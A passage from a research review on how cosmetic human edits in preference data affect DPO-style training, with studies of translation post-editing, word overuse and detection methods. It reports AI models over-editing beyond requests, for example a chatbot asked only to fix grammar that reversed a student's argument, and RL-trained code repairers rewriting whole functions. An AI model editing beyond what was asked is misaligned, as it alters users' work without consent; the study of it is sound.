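*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that training on one pair also changes the probability of similar answers in other pairs, and suggests that this interference contributes to displacement. A dataset with thousands of similar synonym swaps could therefore have effects that are hard to predict from a single swap.

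### Fixes that trust the label

Several methods keep the winner from becoming less probable. Pal and colleagues proposed DPOP, which adds a penalty whenever the winner's probability falls below its level in the reference copy. Others, including Misra and colleagues in their combined training, add an imitation term to the loss. In the refusal experiment, an imitation term prevented the drop in refusals, but Razin and colleagues got a larger improvement by training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers they scored as least alike. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity between winning and losing answers as an important cause of displacement.

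Newer methods treat individual tokens differently. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied models that turn text into structured records, where a correct record and an incorrect one may differ by a single label. They found that part of DPO's training signal went to brackets, field names and other text that both records shared. Their method adds an imitation term only for tokens in the winner that still have a low probability under the model. In a test on clinical messages, DPO lowered a small Qwen model's score for identifying the main categories by 5.1 points and DPOP by 3.6, while TAB-PO raised it by 5.4. *GAW-PO* (2026) instead reduces the penalty on any token in the loser where that penalty would interfere with preferred behaviour.

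All of these methods except filtering assume that the winner is better. Fodeh and colleagues could rely on this because they made their losing records by inserting errors into correct ones. With a cosmetic edit, the improbable token in the winner may be a synonym that the annotator typed for show, and Fodeh and colleagues' method would make the model more likely to use it. Protecting the shared words can prevent collateral damage, but the model still learns the pointless swap. Filtering out similar pairs could remove cosmetic edits, but it could also remove a correction from "higher" to "lower".

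### The case for small revisions

Some researchers want the two answers in a pair to be as similar as possible. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that when two answers differ in length, tone, structure and accuracy all at once, training can't isolate the difference that made one better. A small revision that fixes only what is wrong gives a clearer training signal. This argument relies on the same cancellation that makes a cosmetic edit influential. If an annotator corrects "higher" to "lower" and changes nothing else, a developer wants training to concentrate on that word.

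To test the idea, the researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model, to improve each answer with as few changes as possible. For comparison, they had GPT-4 Turbo answer the same prompts from scratch. They also made pairs of Llama's own answers and had GPT-4 Turbo choose the better one in each. They then trained Llama on each dataset using several methods and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

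The revisions produced the largest gain, 7.65 percentage points, compared with 4.65 for pairs of Llama's own answers and 2.45 for answers written from scratch. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the winning answers in both the revised and from-scratch datasets, so the strength of the writer can't explain the difference between those two. However, each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints in a training run, so all three are inflated. The average gain across the checkpoints of the best run was 2.93 points.

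The advantage of revisions also depended on the training method. The 7.65-point gain came from a new method that explicitly raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. With ordinary DPO, the best gain from revisions was 0.55 points, compared with 4.00 from pairs of Llama's own answers. On a later version of the benchmark, DPO did about equally well with both datasets. These results therefore give little evidence that revisions make better pairs for ordinary DPO.

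These revisions were also much larger than a synonym swap. Turning the original answer into the revised one took an average of 1,108 single-character changes, compared with 1,258 for turning one of Llama's own answers into another. The results therefore provide little evidence about pairs that differ by only a word or two, whether the change is corrective or cosmetic.

Even an editor with good instructions can mix useful changes with pointless ones. In the researchers' published example, Llama answered that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris, and GPT-4 Turbo corrected this to three. It also changed "we can use the following criteria" to "let's consider the following criteria". Both changes are in the winning answer, and its label doesn't distinguish between them.

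## Do trained models show the effects of human edits?

In the "However" and "But" calculation, every edit was pointless. Real edits are a mix of corrections, matters of taste and needless changes. Only a few researchers have reported in detail what happens when a model learns from such edits.

### Translators' corrections as preferences

Berger and colleagues trained a model on corrections from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Each example has an English sentence, a machine translation and a post-editor's version. The data included 7,000 German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 Russian ones from Microsoft Office material. The post-editors left 6.4% of the German translations and 56.7% of the Russian ones unchanged, so the Russian editors evidently did not feel obliged to change every sentence.

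The researchers trained TowerBase, a multilingual language model, in five ways. The first was imitation of the post-edits. The second was identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that trains toward a fixed gap between winner and loser instead of an ever larger one. The third was IPO with an imitation term added to the loss. The fourth and fifth applied these two preference methods after a first round of imitation. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XL, a model that estimates translation quality, on sentences held out from training.

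| Translations | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Original machine translations | 92.78 | 93.07 |
| Human post-edits | 95.55 | 95.29 |
| TowerBase before training | 94.33 | 85.50 |
| Imitation | 95.63 | 95.29 |
| IPO | 95.87 | 89.65 |
| IPO with imitation term | 95.67 | 95.55 |
| Imitation, then IPO | 95.87 | 95.62 |
| Imitation, then IPO with imitation term | 95.91 | 95.85 |

In both languages, the last method's translations scored significantly higher than the human post-edits. IPO alone did poorly in Russian because TowerBase often translated the instructions instead of the sentence, and training it on which of two translations is better did little to correct that. The researchers also used the metric behind these scores to decide when to stop training, which favours their models somewhat. A second automatic metric also ranked the last method above plain imitation, but no human judges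 compared the translations.

These results are good evidence that the post-edits improved the text on average, at least by this metric, but weak evidence about how many of them did. The German post-edits scored an average of 2.8 points higher than the originals. That could happen if every edited sentence gained about 3 points, or if three in ten gained about 10 points and the rest gained nothing.

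Berger and colleagues also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two versions of each edited sentence, measured by the average log-probability of their tokens. Before training, TowerBase gave the post-edit the higher probability in 57.8% of German test pairs and 59.5% of Russian ones. After training with the last method in the table, these figures rose to 69.3% and 68.4%.

The other 42% of the German edits were not necessarily needless. A model's probabilities reflect how usual a wording is, so a translator who replaces a common but wrong term with a rare correct one can make the sentence less probable. A needless synonym can make it more probable if the new word is more common. The edits in the 31% of German pairs where the model still gave the original a higher probability after training are not necessarily cosmetic either. IPO works on how far the two probabilities have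 moved since training began, so a pair can respond to training without a change in which version is more probable.

Some of the side effects described in the previous section also appear in the probabilities after training on real edits. Training the model to imitate the post-edits also made the original translations more probable, although it never trained on them. In Russian, where the edits were lighter, the originals gained more probability than the post-edits did. IPO alone made both versions less probable.

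### Learning taste from professional writers

The LAMP corpus, in which trained writers edited paragraphs by language models, offers a different test because the edits didn't have to stay faithful to a source text. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, used 1,000 of LAMP's 1,282 pairs of original and edited paragraphs to train reward models for writing quality. Their best model learned both to pick the edited paragraph from each pair and to predict the 1-to-10 scores the writers had given each version.

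The researchers tested the reward model on 4,729 judgements from five datasets, and it agreed with the human verdict 74.3% of the time on average. GPT-4o, given no examples, agreed 40.9% of the time. Part of the reward model's success may come from recognising human writing, since the AI detector Pangram reached 65.0% with no training on edits. But the reward model also scored 67.3% on a dataset that compares two human texts, where Pangram did no better than chance, so it had learned something about quality as well. It scored only 51.0% on votes by ordinary users of a public chatbot-comparison site. Professional taste may differ from public taste, or the votes may be too noisy to predict.

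Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to choose among edits. GPT-4o and a Llama model wrote 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, and versions of those models fine-tuned on LAMP produced 20 revisions of each draft. The researchers discarded revisions that the reward model scored below the draft. For each draft, three of the nine professional writers in the study ranked the draft, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision.

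The highest-scoring revisions had an average rank of 1.58, where 1 is best. Random revisions averaged 2.09 and drafts 2.26. Revising a draft in the style of professional editors therefore helped only a little, even after the revisions with the lowest reward-model scores had been removed. Choosing the highest-scoring of many revisions helped much more.

In another test, the researchers applied the LAMP writers' edits to each paragraph one at a time, and the median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit. They take this as a sign that the reward model is sensitive to small improvements. But the model was trained on pairs in which the edited version was always labeled better, so it might also raise the score for a needless change that resembles the writers' usual ones. In the ranking experiment, an individual expert agreed with the reward model only 55% of the time when two texts differed by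 half a point or less, so a rise of 0.2 is weak evidence that any particular edit made a paragraph better.

### Correcting translations that are already good

If needless edits teach a model to edit needlessly, the effect should be easiest to see in automatic post-editing systems. These systems learn from the same kind of examples that Berger and colleagues used, but they receive the machine's translation along with the source sentence and have to correct it, so they can learn directly what human editors change and what they leave alone. When such a system changes a passage that was already right, researchers call it over-correction.

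WMT's competitions compare every system with a "do-nothing" baseline that returns the translation untouched. In *Findings of the WMT 2018 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing* (Chatterjee, Negri and colleagues, 2018), teams corrected German translations from an older phrase-based system and from a neural one. On the phrase-based output, the best team changed 82% of the sentences. Of those, 68% moved closer to the human post-edit and 20% moved further away. On the neural output, which was better to begin with, the best team changed only 27% of the sentences, of which 47% moved closer and 28% moved further away. The weakest team's systems worsened about three-quarters of the neural sentences they changed.

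Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the quality of the translations. Post-editors left 25% of the neural test sentences unchanged, compared with 15% of the phrase-based ones, and a system can make such sentences worse by editing them. The teams also had less than half as much real training data for the neural output as for the phrase-based output. The type of translation system seems to matter less, since teams in 2017 gained equally little on phrase-based translations that were about as good as the neural ones.

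This scoring exaggerates the harm because it counts any change the human editor didn't make as an error. When the organisers also accepted matches with a separate human translation, the edit rate fell by 0.97 points for the best phrase-based entry but by only 0.48 for the do-nothing baseline. Some of the penalised changes were evidently acceptable alternatives, as are many of human translators' preferential edits.

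The 2023 competition, on translations into Marathi, was even harder. Bhattacharyya, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023), in *Findings of the WMT 2023 Shared Task on Automatic Post-Editing*, report that no entry submitted on time did better than leaving the translations unedited. About 45% of the test sentences were already perfect or nearly so, and about 20% were too poor to repair. One team prompted GPT-3.5 to make the corrections. Its main entry changed 98.9% of the sentences and moved 79% of those further from the human version.

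Human raters were much less critical of that entry, scoring it 64.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.9 for the untouched translations. Rewriting almost every sentence had left the average quality about the same. The human post-edits scored 83.8, so the editors improved the translations considerably overall, even if some of their changes were needless.

Across the rounds from 2015 to 2022, the worse the original translations were, the more the best system improved them, with a correlation above 0.83. The two datasets that Berger and colleagues used are near the extremes. On the German data, the best competitor lowered the edit rate by 11.35 points. On the Russian data, the best competitor did 0.43 points worse than leaving the translations unchanged. The training examples there included thousands of sentences that editors had not changed, but these were evidently not enough to prevent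 harmful corrections.

Neither of the two systems in *Why Predicting Post-Edition is so Hard?* (Wisniewski, Pécheux and Yvon, 2015) improved the translations in the first competition, and the paper attributes this mainly to inconsistency in the human editors' annotations. If one editor replaces a phrase and another leaves it, a system has no rule to learn. Cosmetic edits would add to this inconsistency, since people who change words for show have no reason to change the same ones, but so would sincere differences in taste. Chatterjee and colleagues also link that year's poor results to the text, which was less repetitive than in most later rounds and gave systems fewer chances to reuse a correction.

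Over-correction is still a problem for these systems. Deoghare, Kanojia and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Giving the Old a Fresh Spin*, reduced it by giving the system estimates of which words were wrong as it made corrections. This improved edit rates by 0.65 points for German, 1.86 for Hindi and 1.44 for Marathi. This suggests that some over-correction comes from poor error detection, which could happen even if every human edit in the training data were essential.

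### Where did "nuanced" come from?

People can also shape a model's wording without typing any of it. Language models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", and Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether human preferences are responsible. They had two versions of a small Llama model continue 9,853 medical abstracts written in 2020. One had only basic training, and Meta had trained the other further to follow instructions, partly with DPO. The further-trained version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the basic one.

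That comparison cannot isolate the effect of human feedback, because the further training also included examples to imitate and safety measures. The researchers therefore had the further-trained model write many versions of the same abstracts and made 30 pairs of versions similar in length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They recruited 400 people to choose between the versions in each pair, 90% in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, because developers often hire annotators in lower-income countries. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% were for the version with more of the favoured words.

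The main test makes the result look more secure than it is, because it treats all 4,039 choices as independent even though each person judged up to 20 pairs and each pair received about 135 judgements. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested its estimate against zero instead of 50%. The estimate's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only about 1.5 standard errors above an even split, short of the usual threshold for significance.

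The word "nuanced" does not fit the explanation well. People chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that readers may have come to notice the word and dislike it.

Even a preference as slight as 52.4% can have a noticeable effect. By the formula used in the word-swap calculation, DPO at strength 0.1 would raise the odds of the favoured version 2.6-fold. But "nuanced" became more than 80 times as frequent, so either annotators once liked it much more than these participants did or something else contributed. The experiment also does not test whether editors add such words, because participants chose between finished texts.

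### Models that edit too much

Current chatbots also make needless changes when people ask them to edit. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to three smaller commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and asked for anything from a general revision to minimal edits or grammar corrections only.

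The changes were measured by turning each essay into a list of numbers that represents its content. The students' revisions were small and went in many directions, while the models' revisions were larger and went in much the same direction, even when the models were asked for grammar or minimal edits. When asked for minimal edits, the models still increased the use of adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

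These lists of numbers depend on wording as well as meaning, so a large shift does not prove that an essay's argument changed. In one published example, the argument did change. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars. Anthropic's model, asked to correct only the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". This reverses the student's reason, so it conflicts with the conclusion.

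The expert comments may have encouraged some of the changes, since many of them were about content and conflicted with any instruction to fix only grammar. But the students had the same comments and changed less, and the models' shifts in emotional language were even larger without comments.

The models consistently add adjectives and remove pronouns. Under the test of direction described earlier, this pattern looks more like taste or habit than like changes made for show.

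It is easier to tell necessary changes from needless ones in computer code, because tests can check whether a repair works. In *When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026), the researchers put one or two small bugs into each of 400 working Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair in advance. Where *C* is the faulty code, *G* the known repair and *M* the model's repair, they calculated the excess as

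$$E = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Here *d* is the number of code tokens that have to change, divided by the length of the longer version. A repair that changes as much as the known one has an excess of 0. In one case, GPT-5.4 replaced five lines with 60 to repair a bug that needed a one-line change. Its repair and the one-line repair passed the same tests.

Across 50 combinations of models and settings, the average excess was 0.195 when the researchers asked only for the bug to be fixed. It fell by a third, to 0.131, when they added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the larger edits had not made the repairs more reliable. Since a few words made this much difference, some of the over-editing probably comes from how models interpret an open request. Vague guidelines may affect annotators in the same way.

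Few of these changes resemble a synonym swap. Among 530 working repairs with a very high excess, 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, 63% solved the task in a new way instead of fixing the old code, and 35% changed what the function returned or affected (a repair could fall into several categories). A person who inspected 100 such repairs found unnecessary edits in 82% of those that could be classified, and the rest were valid alternative solutions.

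### Are human edits to blame?

Over-editing can grow without any human edits. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models insert bugs into working programs, then used reinforcement learning to train the models to fix them. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers and learns from the rewards it receives. When the models were rewarded only for correctness, they repaired more programs but made larger and larger changes. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python and on Verilog, a language for designing chips. A "small" repair is one that works and changes no more than the reference solution does.

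| Reward | Python, correct | Python, correct and small | Verilog, correct | Verilog, correct and small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 86.3% | 60.7% | 57.4% | 36.7% |
| Correctness | 89.8% | 47.4% | 68.4% | 8.5% |
| Correctness and smaller edits | 91.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 68.1% |

A reward for correctness alone gives a one-line repair and a complete rewrite the same score, so training doesn't discourage a model that succeeds by rewriting. Adding a penalty for larger edits reversed the trend without making the repairs less reliable. Zhu and colleagues found much the same with another Qwen model. On types of bug it had not seen in training, its average excess was 0.189 after training on correctness alone and 0.050 when the reward also accounted for edit size.

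This does not rule out an effect of human edits in other settings, because preference pairs can also affect how much code a model changes. Zhu and colleagues trained the same model with DPO to prefer the smallest of its own working repairs to the largest, and its average excess on unfamiliar bugs was 0.092. If such pairs can teach restraint, pairs that favour needless edits could presumably teach a model to make them. *PAFT* (2026) describes a related method that uses the code shared by a program's faulty and repaired versions as a signal of what to preserve.

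Most edited pairs teach a model which wording to use when it answers a question, not how to edit, because they don't present the first answer as a draft to revise. Cosmetic edits in these pairs could plausibly give a model odd habits of wording, but a tendency to rewrite other people's essays would have to arise indirectly.

The evidence from models that learn to revise is mixed. After NVIDIA's editing model was trained to imitate human edits, it tended to return answers unchanged rather than over-correct them. Automatic post-editing systems do over-correct, but the competition organisers did not sort the human edits in the training data into necessary and needless ones. They explain the over-correction by noting that good translations contain few errors to fix and many correct passages that a change could make worse. This explanation would hold even if the human editors had made no needless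 changes.

No published experiment appears to have tested directly whether human cosmetic edits make a model over-edit or overuse certain words. A researcher could have readers compare the original and edited versions of each output without knowing which is which, then train one model on all the pairs and another on only the pairs where readers preferred the edit. A third model, trained on a random sample of pairs the same size as the second model's set, would show how much of any difference came from having less data. Testing for over-editing would also require training examples in which the model is asked to revise a draft.

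## How can cosmetic edits be found in data already collected?

A developer who has kept the model's original answers can look for cosmetic edits without asking anyone to edit again. The records need to include the answers that editors left unchanged. They are more useful if they also show who edited each answer, how long the work took and what the instructions were. The developer has to combine several methods because it takes different evidence to show whether an edit was necessary, whether it improved the answer and why the editor made it.

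### Splitting an answer into separate edits

An annotator may correct one sentence of an answer and pointlessly reword the next, so the developer has to judge each edit separately. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on revision, describes the usual steps for finding edits. Software divides both versions into sentences or paragraphs, matches each one with its counterpart, and marks the words that differ. Programs that only match strings are fast but handle paraphrases and moved text badly. If an annotator moves a sentence from the end of an answer to the beginning, such a program may report a deletion and an unrelated insertion.

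The next step is to group the changed words. *METC* (Matiddi, Drobot and Omelianchuk, 2026) presents a tool for classifying grammatical corrections. The tool merges neighbouring deletions and insertions into one replacement. If an annotator changed "higher" to "lower" in the pasta sentence and "needs more" to "requires additional", this method would find two edits, which is right because the annotator had a different reason for each.

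Words that change for the same reason are not always next to each other. An editor who replaces "The noodles in the pot cook slowly" with "The pasta in the pot cooks slowly" has changed the verb only because the noun changed. Jeong and colleagues, who studied clinical notes, therefore defined an "atomic edit" as the smallest change with a single intention. They had GPT-4o extract these edits and describe the apparent reason for each. Grouping the descriptions revealed kinds of edit more clearly than grouping the notes did.

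Discarding every edit below a certain size would be simpler but unreliable, because the earlier HTER comparison showed that size is a poor guide to importance. Changing one digit in "take 5 tablets" could prevent an overdose, while a complete paraphrase may add no information. Koponen (2016), in *Machine Translation Post-editing and Effort*, found a similar mismatch in English–Spanish news translations. Post-editors changed few words in some sentences they rated as hard work, and many words in some they rated as easy.

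### Sorting edits by type

*Automatic Annotation and Evaluation of Error Types for Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Felice and Briscoe, 2017) introduced ERRANT, a widely used tool for labelling corrections in English. ERRANT identifies each word's part of speech, then applies about 50 rules to put each edit in one of 25 main categories, such as spelling, verb tense or word order. Five specialists rated its labels for 200 edits, and each judged at least 95% of the labels good or acceptable.

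Those ratings show that the labels describe the changes well, not that the changes were necessary. ERRANT is meant for pairs in which the second sentence corrects the first, so it treats every difference as the correction of an error. It classes a change from "color" to "colour" as spelling and one from "speedily" to "quickly" as a replaced adverb. It would probably class both "higher" to "lower" and "more" to "additional" as replaced adjectives, although only the first corrects a mistake. Its "Unnecessary" label means that the original contained a surplus word, not that the edit was unnecessary.

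ERRANT labels many paraphrases "Other", but that label doesn't reliably identify cosmetic edits. *GEE! Grammar Error Explanation with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a check of 100 sentence pairs labeled "Other", in which up to 39% could have had a more precise label. METC is a better starting point, at least in English, because it has a separate group for rephrasing, with labels for wordiness, formality and tone. Rephrasing made up 10.6% of the English edits in its training data but only 0.4% of those in five other European languages.

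Other researchers classify edits by the writer's purpose, but their categories still don't match cosmetic edits. For example, *PRISM-X* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort the changes that 248 people made to a chatbot's instructions. One category, "wording-only cleanup", covers any change to spelling, grammar or phrasing that doesn't change the chatbot's intended behaviour, so it includes both necessary corrections and unnecessary changes.

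Classifiers can also miss most of the relevant edits. *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text* (2022) describes a classifier that sorted edits by intention. Every edit it labelled as a style edit was one, but it found only 7% of the style edits. A developer who used it to count preferential edits would greatly undercount them.

Classification can therefore pick out edits that may have been needless, but it can't identify the motive behind them.

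### Testing whether the meaning changed

To test whether two sentences mean the same thing, one can ask a language model whether each must be true if the other is. The sentences are equivalent if both answers are yes. "Needs more time" and "requires additional time" should pass, while "higher" and "lower" should fail. A test that takes less computation turns each text into a list of numbers and treats two texts as equivalent if their lists are similar enough. Researchers used this kind of test as the loose measure for the LAMP corpus.

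The 2022 classifier gives some idea of how often automatic judgements about meaning can go wrong. It found 69% of the edits that changed the meaning, but only 44% of the edits it flagged had actually done so. Suppose 100 edits in a set of 1,000 change the meaning. At those rates, the classifier would flag 157 edits, 69 of them correctly. The other 843 would pass as harmless rewording, including 31 that changed the meaning. A developer who discarded all 843 might lose some of the most important corrections in the dataset. Newer models may do much better, but the developer can find out only by having experts check a sample of the edits that passed.

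An edit that preserves the meaning, such as changing "water boil" to "water boils", may still have been necessary. So an expert also has to check the original wording for faults.

### Asking readers who did not edit

To find out whether an edit improved the text, the developer can ask readers who didn't help edit it. They should see the user's question and the two versions in random order, without tracked changes or any hint of who wrote what, and choose one version or call a tie. To test a single edit, the developer can apply only that edit to the original answer. Otherwise, readers may choose an answer for its corrected fact and also appear to approve of its new synonyms. Experts should check the facts separately, because readers who don't know the physics could call "higher" and "lower" a tie.

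Many cosmetic edits would pass this test if readers couldn't call a tie. Suppose an edit makes no difference and three readers each have to pick a version. The edited version will win a majority half the time by chance, so a developer who keeps every edit with majority support will keep half of the cosmetic ones. If each reader instead calls a tie 60% of the time and otherwise picks at random, the edited version will get two or more votes only about 10% of the time.

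The same rule would also reject some good edits. If each reader has a 70% chance of preferring a better version, that version will get at least two votes about 78% of the time.

Developers can test a common edit more precisely by pooling every case of the same change. They would still need about 780 independent reader judgements to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55-to-45 preference at the usual significance threshold. Finding no preference in 50 judgements would be little evidence that readers have none.

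Ties also help explain an even split. If most readers call a tie, they probably don't care which wording they get. If few do and the votes divide evenly, some readers may prefer one version and some the other. The comparison tests only whether the edit improved the text, not whether it was needed or why the person made it.

### Counting the chances to make each edit

In the earlier word-swap example, editors changed "However" to "But" 180 times and "But" to "However" 20 times, which looked like a 90% preference for "But". A developer who has the original answers can divide each count by the number of times that editors could have made the change:

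$$\text{swap rate}(a \to b) = \frac{\text{times editors changed } a \text{ to } b}{\text{original answers containing } a}$$

Editors changed "However" in 180 of the 900 answers where they saw it, and "But" in 20 of 100. Both rates are 20%, so the larger number of changes to "However" is not evidence that the editors preferred "But". If they had changed only 2 of the 100 uses of "But", the rates would be 20% and 2%, and the developer would have good evidence that they favoured "But".

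The less common wording limits how much this per-opportunity test can detect. With 20 changes in 100 chances, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%. If editors had changed "But" to "However" only twice in 100 chances, the rate could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 7%.

The test is also less reliable when the two wordings appear in different contexts. Suppose editors change the opening word in 30% of casual answers and 10% of formal ones, whichever word it is. If 800 of the 900 uses of "However" are in formal answers and 90 of the 100 uses of "But" are in casual ones, editors will change "However" 12% of the time and "But" 28% of the time. They will seem to prefer "However", although they treated both words alike in each kind of answer. Comparing the two words separately within casual answers and within formal ones removes the false preference.

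Equal rates can also result from good editing. If "However" was too stiff in 180 of its 900 answers and "But" too abrupt in 20 of its 100, and the editors corrected every case, both rates would again be 20% even though every edit improved its answer. Equal rates therefore rule out only a general preference for one word. Blind readers who see each swap in context can tell such improvements from cosmetic edits.

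Calculating the rates for each annotator also helps, because two annotators with opposite tastes could produce equal combined rates even if each edits in only one direction. By the earlier test of direction, a single annotator who swaps the words both ways in similar contexts probably isn't acting on taste or habit. Signalling is one possible explanation, but there are others.

### Signs in an annotator's record

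People who edit for show are likely to choose edits that take little time or thought. One possible sign is the same substitution repeated across answers on different subjects, such as replacing "needs" with "requires". But a copyeditor following a style guide would also do this.

Another sign is that a person's edit counts cluster just above a required minimum. If a tool rejects submissions with fewer than five changed words, and someone changes five or six words in nearly every answer, that person seems to be editing just enough to meet the minimum. The developer should check the same person's work on tasks without a minimum, because five or six changes may be their normal amount.

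Edits near the start of a text may mean that the annotator stopped reading, or that the model opens its answers with filler that deserves cutting. It is therefore fairer to compare annotators with others who edited the same answers. Early edits are also expected with a tool like onPanda, where the model rewrites everything after a correction.

Working time can reveal annotators who can't have read the text. At 250 words a minute, reading a 300-word answer takes 72 seconds, so an annotator who regularly submits such answers after 20 seconds has skipped most of the text. A long working time is weaker evidence that the annotator did read it, since they may have just left the window open.

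Translation researchers have compared some of these traces with other measures of effort. According to Koponen, a 2011 study by Sousa and colleagues found that evaluators more often rated sentences as easy when post-editors had corrected them quickly. Pauses in typing are harder to interpret, because a translator who stops may be planning, reading or checking. Tatsumi and Roturier found that post-editors differed more in editing time than in number of edits, which is a reason to compare an annotator's time on each item with their own usual time as well as with other annotators' times.

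These studies test whether traces measure effort. No published study appears to have tested whether they also reveal edits made for show. One way to test this would be to check whether annotators with several of these signs make more edits that blind readers call ties. Until someone does, the signs are a reason to examine a person's edits more closely, but not to withhold their pay.

### Describing what a dataset rewards

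These checks are easier when the developer knows what to look for. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that finds patterns in preference data without a predefined list of features to check for. It turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that describes complicated data with a few features at a time, then represents the difference using about four of 32 possible features. A language model describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a regression estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

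In votes from a public chatbot-comparison site, answers with headings, lists and bold text were 19 percentage points more likely to win, and answers that refused the request were 31 points less likely. The researchers note that these are correlations, so a feature may predict votes without causing them, but a model can still learn to produce it.

In edited pairs, the edited version is always the preferred one, so the method would describe what editors tend to add and remove. It might reveal a drift towards formal wording that nobody had thought to check for. It would also show a strong preference for "But" in the word-swap example, because it uses only the pairs and doesn't account for how often editors had the chance to make each change. Its findings are therefore best used to choose which wordings to check with the per-opportunity test.

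The method may also overlook a one-word correction. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the lists of numbers they used are unlikely to represent correctness.

They also estimated preferences for individual annotators. In one dataset, most annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Estimates like these can help a developer tell whether a taste is shared or limited to the habits of a few people.

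In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct the conclusions a model draws from their choices. A language model first generates reasons for choosing each option and condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions, such as privacy or emotional depth. After each choice, people see what the model inferred about their preferences and can reject it. In the experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose movies.

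Removing mistaken inferences improved predictions of people's other choices by 4.5 percentage points for moral dilemmas, but not for movies. Participants who chose movies still preferred the summaries of their taste that included their corrections. People can evidently endorse an account of their preferences that predicts their choices no better, which is another reason for caution about annotators' own explanations of their edits.

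### Rewriting an answer twice

A developer can also test whether a reward model has learned to favour a wording that appears in cosmetic edits. For a single word, a script can replace "needs" with "requires", for example, in many answers and compare the scores. Formality is harder to test because making a whole answer more formal usually changes other things too.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *RATE*. To demonstrate it, they added typos to movie reviews that began with a vowel. When they asked GPT-4o to make one of these reviews begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

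Their solution is to have the model rewrite its own rewrite so that it begins with a vowel again. The typos stay corrected, so the comparison is between two clean texts:

$$\text{effect of the vowel} = R(\text{rewritten twice}) - R(\text{rewritten once})$$

Here *R* is the reward model's score. Both rewrites scored −5.6, so the effect was zero. To estimate an average effect, the researchers repeat this over many texts and reverse the subtraction for those that began with a consonant. As they added typos to more words, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero while the estimate from one rewrite grew more wrong.

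The correction works if the rewriting model makes the same unintended changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of the feature under test. The first condition could fail for formality, because a model may lengthen a text when making it formal and shorten it when making it plain. The result would then mix the effects of formality and length.

The method measures what a reward model rewards. It can't show whether any particular edit was needless or why someone made it. A preference for formal wording is suspicious only if blinded readers don't share it.

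### Removing edits, reducing their weight or calling them ties

Once a developer has identified a cosmetic edit, the simplest response is to remove the pair from the training data. The developer can also keep the pair but give it less weight, or relabel it as a tie. For a tie, the loss has to count both possible winners. If *g* is the edited answer's score minus the original's, and *p* is the share of blind readers who preferred the edited answer, with each tie counting as half a vote, the loss is

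$$L = -p\,\log \sigma(g) - (1-p)\,\log \sigma(-g)$$

With *p* = 1, this is the usual loss for an edited pair. With *p* = 0.5, the loss is smallest when the two scores are equal, so training moves them closer together.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also set *p* to one half for ties, but their loss, as printed, multiplies the gap between the scores by 2*p* − 1. This factor is zero for a tie, so the loss stays at log 2 whatever the scores are, and the tie has the same effect as removing the pair.

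The table shows the result of applying each treatment to the 200 swaps of "However" and "But", together with 200 ordinary comparisons in which readers split evenly between the words. The results hold if DPO at strength 0.1 reaches its best solution, starting from a model that uses "But" in 10% of answers. The last column shows what happens if the developer mistakes a real correction for a cosmetic edit.

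| Treatment | Answers with "But" | Effect on a real correction |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the pairs unchanged | 99.8% | The model learns it |
| Give them a tenth of the weight | 32% | The model learns it more weakly |
| Relabel them as ties | 10% | The model learns that the mistake is just as good |
| Remove them | 10% | The model learns nothing from it |

Reducing the weight is the least effective treatment here. Without the ordinary comparisons it would have no effect, because going from 180 to 20 down to 18 to 2 leaves the ratio unchanged. It makes more sense when the developer has only a weak suspicion, because a real correction keeps some influence. Relabelling the pair as a tie is the riskiest choice if the developer is wrong, so the developer should first run a blind comparison and check the facts. Removing the pair suits cases between these two.

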